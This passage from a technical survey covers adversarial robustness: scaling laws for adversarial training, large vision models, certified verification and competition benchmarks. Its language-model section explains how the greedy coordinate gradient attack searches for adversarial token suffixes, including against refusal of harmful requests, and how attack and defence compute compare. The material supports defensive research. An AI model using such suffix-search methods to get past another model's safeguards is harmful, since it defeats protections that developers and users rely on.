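so worse images raise the remaining loss and reduce the benefit of adding more of them. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The formula also predicted the loss accurately for two image sources that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

The two exponents are almost equal, so the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of the compute budget. With four times the compute, the best network is about twice as large and trains on about twice as many images. This holds only when the images are good. In a separate analysis that took the lowest loss at each level of compute, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.56 for one of the better image sources and 0.73 for the worst. When extra images are poor, more of the budget should therefore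 go into the network.

### Dividing a budget of 10²¹ operations

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the compute for their training runs was always within 1% of

$$\mathrm{FLOPs} \;=\; 7822\,N D$$

The corresponding estimate for language models is 6ND, but there D counts tokens (word fragments). In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and a full training step takes three times as much computation, which gives 6. In a WideResNet, each convolutional weight is used at many positions in the same image. Debenedetti and colleagues counted 77.6 billion operations per forward pass for a network with 266 million parameters, or about 290 per parameter. A TRADES iteration with ten attack steps takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, so it uses 27 × 290, or about 7,800, operations per parameter for each image.

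The constant 7822 is about 1,300 times as large as 6, but adversarial training accounts for only a factor of 9. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from counting whole images instead of tokens. Images with more pixels would raise the constant further, because each weight would act at more positions.

With 10²¹ FLOPs and a network of 150 million parameters, the rule gives

$$D \;=\; \frac{10^{21}}{7822\times 1.5\times 10^{8}} \;\approx\; 850 \text{ million images}$$

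The table compares other ways of spending the same budget, using the published constants and an FID of 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. This accuracy is usually about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Parameters | Training images | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
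| 20 million | 6.4 billion | 0.721 | 71.7% |
| 50 million | 2.6 billion | 0.708 | 72.7% |
| 150 million | 850 million | 0.700 | 73.2% |
| 200 million | 640 million | 0.700 | 73.3% |
| 500 million | 260 million | 0.703 | 73.0% |
| 1 billion | 130 million | 0.710 | 72.5% |

The lowest loss is at about 200 million parameters, although rounding in the published constants could easily move this to 150 million. The loss is almost the same across this range, so the choice matters little. The top two rows are probably too optimistic. Small networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues left most of those runs out of the fit. The formula also assumes that nearly all the images are new, but they generated only 300 million distinct images from their three best sources.

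The loss changes little with network size near its minimum, so a trainer can choose a smaller network that needs less compute for prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size needs about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Their published constants give closer to 14%, because the smaller network needs 2.3 times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues did not vary the number of attack steps, so the scaling law cannot predict the effect of using fewer. By the same count of forward passes, a two-step attack would cut the work per TRADES iteration from 27 to 11. The same compute would then cover about 2.5 times as many images, but the weaker attack would miss more of the worst perturbations.

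All their fits indicated that the previous best network, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. To test this, they trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images with the same compute. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their best network had 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million images, and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. By the 7822 rule, training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly seven times as many as the previous best, for a gain of 3 points under AutoAttack.

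The formula predicts that, if compute is split optimally, a tenfold increase removes about a quarter of the loss that scaling can still reduce. Starting from 10²¹ FLOPs, that would add about 2.5 points of accuracy, and each further tenfold increase would add less.

### How reliable the plateau is

With perfect images, an unlimited network and unlimited data, the loss would fall to E = 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy on the fitted line. With the best images in the study, whose FID raises the remaining loss to 0.56, the limit would be about 84%. Scale could in principle close most of the gap between today's networks and the 84% limit, but going from 84% to 90% would require better images.

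These limits are long extrapolations. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 71% for the largest network and dataset in the main experiments, so the 90% plateau is about 19 points above any result available for the fit. No image source had an FID of 0 either. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula to all seven sources. It gave an E of 0.52, which the same line converts into a plateau of about 87%.

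The fit also covers only WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and architectures, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites both CIFAR-10 studies as evidence that scale alone does not fully solve the problem, at least in computer vision. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies extra compute at prediction time, mostly with smaller models that process both images and text. It does not test whether robustness levels off at 90% as training data and network size grow.

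Bartoldson and colleagues checked the predicted plateau against human performance. Three team members classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified, and later the clean versions of the same images. On average, they classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If people classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

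This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so human accuracy could be lower on images made to fool such a network. The attack did not cause all of the errors. The participants were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions but still misclassified roughly 11% of them. Those errors account for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which estimated human accuracy falls short of 100%.

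The study better supports a narrower claim, that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues added answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers were right, or if one person was right and confident. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the perturbation had added recognisable features of another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for some of the network's errors, but its accuracy on the valid images is still about 17 percentage points below that of people.

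Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The exact figure means little because accuracy barely changes with compute at that scale. With the published constants, the formula gives 88.7% accuracy at 10³⁰ FLOPs and 87.4% at 10²⁷. Reaching 88.7% would take a network with nearly 3 trillion parameters and about 45 trillion distinct 32-pixel-wide images.

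## Very large vision models and language models

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, generating images was the main way to get more training data. Billions of larger photographs are available, but attacking each one takes more computation, so researchers who trained on them had to reduce the computation used for the attack. Language models add another difficulty, because text is made of discrete tokens and PGD's small steps do not turn one token into another.

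### ImageNet on 128 GPUs

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) brought adversarial training to ImageNet and reported robustness to single-step attacks. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) used a much stronger attack, 30-step PGD at ε = 16/255, to train a 152-layer residual network for 110 epochs on 128 GPUs. Each training step took 21 times as much computation as an ordinary one, by the unit count used earlier.

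Their attack pushed each image towards one class chosen at random from the 1,000. An attacker who accepts any wrong class has more ways to succeed, so their accuracies cannot be compared with the ImageNet results below.

Xie and Yuille found that batch normalisation, which relies on minibatch statistics, can ruin robustness when a minibatch mixes clean and attacked images. The table shows accuracy under attacks of 10 and 2,000 steps.

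| Training images | Normalisation | Clean | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | Shared batch statistics | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Clean and attacked | Separate batch statistics | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked | Within each image | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Attacked only | Batch statistics | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Attacked only | Fixed statistics in the last 10 epochs | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |

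Attacked images produced activations with larger means and variances than clean ones, so statistics computed on a mixture of the two suited neither. Keeping separate statistics or normalising each image on its own solved the problem. The problem did not arise at ε = 8/255, perhaps because the two kinds of image differ less.

The least robust network in the table would have ranked first in a 10-step test. The effect was even larger when Xie and Yuille trained a network on the same mixture with a 10-step attack. That network scored 56.6% under 10 steps and 3.2% under 2,000 steps.

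Training on attacked images alone was much less sensitive to the number of attack steps. Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 reduced the unit count by almost a factor of five but lowered accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by only 3.3 points.

Depth also helped adversarial training more than ordinary training. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, but only 0.5 points of accuracy for networks trained on clean images. Robust accuracy rose from 42.2% at 152 layers to 46.7% at 638 layers.

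### Cheap pre-training, then a stronger attack

Later work replaced residual networks with newer designs. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme that worked for both. They also replaced the layer that cuts up the image with a short stack of convolutions. Their largest ConvNeXt had 198 million parameters and started from pretrained weights. It reached 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, and 59.4% on images 320 pixels wide instead of 224.

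Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, went up to a billion parameters and more than a billion images. Their method, AdvXL, splits training into two stages:

1. A long pre-training stage uses small images, usually 112 pixels wide, and an attack of one or two steps.
2. A short fine-tuning stage uses images 224 pixels wide and a 3-step attack.

Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter as many patches, so each pass takes about a quarter of the computation. With a ViT-B/16 (a base-sized transformer with 16-pixel patches) on ImageNet, pre-training at 112 pixels instead of 224 lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three-quarters of the patches saved as much computation but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%, probably because shrinking an image preserves more of its content. These figures and those in the next table are for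 a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 4/255.

The attack could be weak during pre-training as long as it was stronger during fine-tuning. Pre-training with one, two or three attack steps led to about 52.5% robust accuracy after fine-tuning. Using one step instead of three during fine-tuning lowered this to 50.6%. Before fine-tuning, the network pre-trained with one step had 39.3% robust accuracy, so it evidently did not suffer from the catastrophic overfitting that can ruin single-step training.

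### From a million images to a billion

Web images come with captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues took a text encoder from CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions, and kept it fixed. It turns each caption into a vector t of length 1, and the network being trained turns each image into a vector h of the same kind. For image i in a batch, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

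where τ is a learned scale. This is cross-entropy with the batch's captions as the classes, and the full loss averages it with a matching term that picks the right image for each caption. The attack changes the pixels to make the image match its own caption less well than the others. Training therefore needs no fixed list of classes.

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results as they enlarged the network, the dataset and the number of images processed. ImageNet-21K has about 13 million labelled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned ones and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. Compute is relative to the first row.

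| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Pre-training images processed | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
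| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule, the same move added 2.2 points. More varied data added 1.4 points for ViT-L even when the number of images processed stayed the same. These results agree with the CIFAR-10 finding that network and dataset should grow together.

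Robust accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute from the first row to the last. The CIFAR-10 scaling law predicts only about 2.5 points for the next tenfold increase from 10²¹ FLOPs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet runs used half the radius, began with much less compute and could draw on a large supply of new real images. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation, but they fitted no scaling law, and their last row changes the network, dataset and schedule at once.

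Their largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier network, with 197 million parameters and no training images beyond ImageNet, had reached 59.6% under AutoAttack. The ViT-g also reached 70.4% accuracy against l2 attacks of radius 2, which it had not trained on. Image resolution affects l2 accuracy, because a perturbation of fixed l2 length is fainter when it spreads over more pixels. Testing at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised the l2 accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt from 47.0% to 56.2%. The ViT-g finished training on images 336 pixels wide, so its lead over networks tested at 224 pixels is partly due to image size.

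The published compute total for the ViT-g, 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations, matches a count of one multiplication per weight and patch for each attack or training step, which leaves out additions and backward passes. Counted in the same way as the CIFAR-10 runs, the total is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about twice what Bartoldson and colleagues needed for their best CIFAR-10 network. The total is this low because the ViT-g processed images 84 pixels wide in 14-pixel patches for most of its training, and so used each weight only about 36 times per image. A WideResNet uses each weight about 145 times on a CIFAR-10 image, even though that image is less than half as wide.

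Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-resolution images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute. An image has 16 times as many patches at 336 pixels as at 84, and the third attack step increases compute by another third, which gives a factor of about 21.

### Synthetic ImageNet images and multimodal models

Generated images had earlier improved robustness on ImageNet by less than a percentage point. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used more synthetic data and a larger network, and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack. If the attack radius was also 4/255, this slightly exceeds the result from web images. They also observed that the loss could begin to oscillate during training, which led to overfitting, and proposed ways to reduce the oscillation.

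Robust image networks can also serve as vision encoders in multimodal language models. The encoder processes an image before the language model does, so an attack on the pixels has to work through it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares models built on ordinary CLIP encoders with those built on robust ones, keeping the encoder frozen while fine-tuning the rest of the model. In most of its comparisons at ε = 4/255, AdvXL encoders gave better results than FARE and Sim-CLIP, which adversarially fine-tune an existing CLIP encoder. This suggests that robustness learned during large-scale pre-training can carry over to tasks the encoder was not trained for.

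### What scale does without adversarial training

Larger models also become less sensitive to many kinds of image change without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed test images in six ways, including random colour shifts, semi-transparent geometric masks, noise and blur, and artistic renditions. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after the change.

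Fitted separately, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But teams usually train larger models on more data, and the two quantities had a correlation of 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data almost disappeared:

$$\text{attack success (\%)} \;=\; 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

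with D the number of training images and N the number of parameters. Most of the 3.2 points therefore seems to reflect the size of the models that received more data.

Individual models depart far from these trends. The fit on size alone predicts an attack success rate of about 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters, but the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all the models. DINOv2-G was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well, and most CLIP models did worse than expected from the amount of their training data. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than its quantity. The evidence is observational, and the models also differ in architecture and training objective.

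None of these changes is a worst case, because the attacker never uses the model's gradients or searches for the most harmful change to a particular image. The results therefore provide little information about the inner maximum. In contrast, Xie and Yuille used the 2,000-step attack to test a network trained only on clean ImageNet images. Even after they adjusted its normalisation layers on attacked images, its accuracy was 0%.

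Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on masked images. The networks generalised to masks with new shapes, but not to masks with new colours.

### The inner maximisation for text

A language model converts each token from a fixed vocabulary into a vector called an embedding. A common threat model lets the adversary append a few tokens to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. Because tokens are discrete, the adversary cannot search an ε-ball of small changes around the prompt.

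Gradients can still suggest which tokens to try. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token a with token b changes the loss by roughly

$$g\cdot(e_b-e_a)$$

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. This linear estimate is unreliable because the jump between embeddings is large. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard attack of this kind, therefore uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. It runs the model on a batch of candidate suffixes, keeps the best and repeats.

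With 128 candidates per iteration, 64 iterations take more than 8,000 forward passes for a single training example, whereas ten PGD steps on an image take the equivalent of 20. Reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt makes most of the search's passes much shorter, but the search still takes a lot of compute.

Attacking the embeddings directly avoids the search over tokens. If E(x) is the list of embeddings for the text x, the inner problem becomes

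$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,E(x)+\delta,\,y)$$

and PGD applies as it does to pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed training of this kind in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues studied in the same year, adds δ to the activations of a hidden layer instead. Each attack step then runs only the layers above the perturbation. If it enters halfway up the network, a step takes about half as much computation.

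The worst-case loss over continuous perturbations can be higher or lower than the worst-case loss over token substitutions. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and the input is the token at 0. A ball of radius 0.5 around the input contains no other token, so training on it covers no token substitutions. A ball of radius 1.5 contains the token at 1 but not the one at 3, and the loss may be highest at 0.7, which is not the embedding of any token. Only attacks that use actual tokens can show whether training on embeddings or activations has made a model robust to adversarial text.

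### Robustness and language-model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, measures how attack and defence change with model size. It covers ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion to classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models suit this comparison because they were all trained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens.

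Six of the tasks were classification tasks. Two were standard, spotting spam and judging whether film reviews are positive. In two others, the model chose the more helpful or more harmless of two conversations, and the last two were simple comparisons of passwords or word lengths. A seventh task measured whether models refused harmful requests. Attack success was the share of examples that a model handled correctly before the attack but not after it.

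Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were only sometimes more robust. In classifying film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more robustly, but the versions tested had already had safety training.

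For adversarial training, Howe and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Attack 200 examples with GCG, using the current model, and add them to a pool.
2. Train on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest clean. The sampling favours recent attacks and those with a high loss.
3. Make the attack stronger, rising from 8 iterations at the start of training to 64 at the end.

Keeping old attacks in a pool spreads the computation needed to find them over several rounds, although attacks found against an earlier version of the model may no longer be the strongest. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved.

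Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. Each round took more computation, however, and they still needed more in total. Large models that started out more robust remained so, but their advantage did not grow.

Adversarial training took little compute compared with pretraining. On the spam task, a GCG attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each example succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, even though it used a tenth as much compute on each example as the whole of adversarial training.

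Robustness carried over to some attacks not used in training. Models trained on GCG also resisted a GCG attack with twice as many iterations, and BEAST, a weaker attack that needs no gradients. When the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, which is a small and easy change to make, no model was reliably protected.

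### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to keep up with a defender. Let D be the compute used for adversarial training, and A the compute per example that GCG needs for a 2% success rate. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope s of the line relating them corresponds to

$$A \;\propto\; D^{\,s}$$

If s were 1, doubling the compute used for adversarial training would force the attacker to double their compute to keep the same success rate. In the experiments, s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could maintain that rate while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. With s = 0.5, for instance, four times as much adversarial training would only double the compute an attack needs. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

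The argument that defence may win in the long run is based on the effect of model size. For larger models, the line moved up and to the left, so attacks took more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If this continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it, even though s is below 1 at each size.

Sample efficiency can produce such a shift. In a model ten times larger, every attack iteration and every training round takes about ten times as much computation. If the larger model needs only half as many training rounds to withstand the same number of attack iterations, the attacker needs ten times as much computation and the defender only five times as much. Larger models can therefore favour the defender even when they are less compute-efficient to train.

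The trend will continue only if the number of rounds keeps falling as models grow, and these experiments stop at about 12 billion parameters. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model and to run it for every user. However, the defender does adversarial training only once, while the attacker has to spend compute on each example.

Both lines also depend on the algorithms. A more efficient attack would reduce the compute an attacker needs. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to find training examples, and that attacks on embeddings or activations might change the slope in the defender's favour. Their main evidence comes from binary classifiers. The experiments also did not include other defences that developers of the most capable models probably use, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs.

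## Checking the result and choosing between methods

Howe and colleagues could measure robustness only against the attacks they ran. For a small enough image classifier, a verifier can also give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A full check measures clean accuracy, accuracy under a strong ensemble of attacks, and certified accuracy on the same test images, using the same norm and ε for the attacks and the verifier. True robust accuracy on those images lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

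### One network, measured three ways

Melis and colleagues report clean, attacked and verified accuracy for their AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10, at ε = 2/255 in the l-infinity norm. The network classified 7,921 of the 10,000 test images correctly. The attack suite AutoAttack found misclassified perturbations of 1,082 of those, which left 6,839. The verifier proved 6,508 of these robust and could not determine whether the other 331 were. True robust accuracy is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%.

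The width of this range matters when we compare two networks. The next table adds a CC-DIST network, which was trained to imitate a teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher.

| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 3.3% |
| CC-DIST | 81.0% | 70.0% | 59.8% | 10.2% |
| Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | None of 10 images tried | Up to 72.4% |

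AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy, but CC-DIST could be the more robust network, because its range of possible robust accuracy contains all of AD-CERT's. The teacher could be more robust than either. Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as approximately zero, but the verifier's failure on ten images is weak evidence for that. A verifier that could prove 26% of all test images robust would still fail on all ten of a random sample about 5% of the time.

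Both ends of the range also have sampling error. At an accuracy near 67%, the 95% margin is about ±0.9 percentage points with 10,000 images and ±2.9 with 1,000. Tuning on the test set, as Kaulen and colleagues did in their main experiments, adds a bias that using more images does not remove.

### Gradient masking

Measuring robustness with attacks fails most often because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to attacks but the network is no more robust. Suppose a classifier scores the correct class 1 point above the next, and someone multiplies all its final scores by 1,000. Its predictions stay the same, so it is exactly as easy to fool. But the computer now rounds the correct class's probability to 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Accuracy under PGD rises almost to clean accuracy.

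Rounding the pixels inside the network has a similar effect, since a rounding step has zero gradient almost everywhere. Random changes to the input can also mislead an attack, because each gradient is computed for a slightly different network.

Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- Random search, which uses no gradients, breaks images that gradient attacks missed.
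- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps, as it did for some of Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks.
- Accuracy stays well above zero when ε is so large that the adversary can turn any image into any other.

None of these signs is necessary, so their absence does not show that an attack found the worst perturbation.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to avoid the failures that come from poorly chosen attack settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

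- The first is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- The same search then runs on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring rival classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within the ball.
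- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores.

The different loss in the second attack is the difference-of-logits ratio. In its basic form, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ as the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio, so the rescaling that stopped PGD has no effect here.

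At the standard settings, testing an image that survives every attack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, equivalent to roughly 9,000 forward passes. Testing a CIFAR-10 network with 70% robust accuracy therefore takes about half as much computation as training it for 100 epochs with a 10-step attack.

Researchers can end up designing defences that happen to defeat a fixed suite of attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard, therefore invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, which target one particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. If a defence includes a rounding step, for example, the attacker can treat the step as if it did nothing during the backward pass. If it makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws.

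In October 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 8 points below the 2024 result of Bartoldson and colleagues.

### Complete verification by branch and bound

A verifier that computes a single bound often fails on images that are in fact robust. Branch and bound closes the gap by dividing the problem into easier parts. Melis and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues both used α,β-CROWN, which combines this search with the optimised linear bounds described earlier. For each image it works roughly as follows:

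1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the image is robust.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and create two branches, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is exactly linear in each branch, so it no longer needs a triangle.
3. Bound both branches, discard any with a positive bound and split the rest again.

The search ends with a proof when no branches are left, with an adversarial example if it finds one, or without an answer if time runs out. It is complete because fixing every ReLU in a branch leaves a linear problem, which a solver can settle exactly.

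One split is enough to verify the small network used to illustrate the convex bounds. Its margin is 0.8 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, and the fast dual bound before splitting is −0.075. When x is negative, both units are off and the margin is 0.8. When x is positive, the first unit equals x and the second unit's input ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5. The fast bound on the margin then becomes 0.55 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both branches, so the network is robust.

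In that example the split also halves the range of the input. In a real network, the condition that a unit's input ẑ is positive cuts the ball along a complicated surface, and recomputing every range for every branch would take too long. The β in α,β-CROWN handles the condition with a multiplier. Since ẑ is at least 0 in the branch, subtracting βẑ can only lower the margin m when β is positive or zero, so

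$$\min_{\text{branch}} m \;\ge\; \min_{\text{ball}}\,(m-\beta\hat z)$$

The verifier computes a linear bound on the right-hand side and adjusts β by gradient steps to raise it.

The number of branches can double with every split, so n unstable ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ branches. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. That is enough for about 15 levels of splitting if no branch closes early, and ten times as much hardware adds only three more levels. Most of the speed has to come from networks with few unstable ReLUs, whose branches close early. This is why Tjeng and colleagues, using a related method, verified the certified MNIST network so much faster than the PGD-trained one.

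Li and colleagues focus on control problems, where the verifier can split the input box instead of the ReLUs. This works well when the network has only a few input values, but it is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

A longer time limit often adds little. Kaulen and colleagues found that 100 seconds per image was enough to compare methods on CIFAR-10, while Tiny-ImageNet needed 250.

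### What the 2026 competition asked of verifiers

The annual verification competition gives a good idea of the sizes current tools attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems with time limits totalling 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes each. The table shows some of the benchmarks.

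| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Residual network, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

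Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty here. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the adversary change only one pixel, which leaves far fewer units unstable than an l-infinity ball would. The transformers have only two or three layers and are tested at ε = 1/255, but their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs. The proposers also filtered the transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet sets to remove images that a simple linear bound could verify.

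α,β-CROWN came first of thirteen tools, running on a machine with one 24 GB GPU. Vibecheck came second, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The entry in ninth place, SuperSimple, runs PGD and then linear bounds, with no branching at all. It is a sensible first check for anyone who wants to know whether a network needs a slower verifier.

Verifiers can also be wrong. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. SobolBox, another entry, sometimes reports that a property holds because its search found no violation, and its developer acknowledges that such results are unsound. Rounding is a subtler problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs in finite precision. In 2026 the organisers began checking claimed counterexamples against the original input limits with no tolerance, because a tolerance could allow a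 proof and a counterexample to both count as correct.

### The families side by side

The table compares the main approaches. Training compute is relative to an ordinary training step, and prediction compute is the number of forward passes through the network. Percentages are comparable only when the dataset, norm and radius are the same.

| Family | Training loss against the true worst case | Guarantee | Cost per training step | Cost to predict or verify | Largest scale shown | Strong published results |
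|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Below | None | About 8 times for 10 attack steps | 1 pass to predict, about 9,000 to test a surviving image | ImageNet and web images, 1 billion parameters | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255: 73.7% under AutoAttack. ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255: 71.0% under AutoAttack |
| Certified training with IBP | Above, or either side for mixed losses | Deterministic, per image | 2 to 3 times, more with an added attack | 1 pass to predict, up to 1,000 seconds to verify | ImageNet at 64 pixels, 8 million parameters | Melis and colleagues, CIFAR-10, l-infinity: 65.1% certified at 2/255, 35.8% at 8/255 |
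| Linear-relaxation training | Above | Deterministic, per image | IBP plus one backward pass at best | As for IBP | Reduced-size ImageNet | Kaulen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, l-infinity: 60.9% certified at 2/255, 34.4% at 8/255 |
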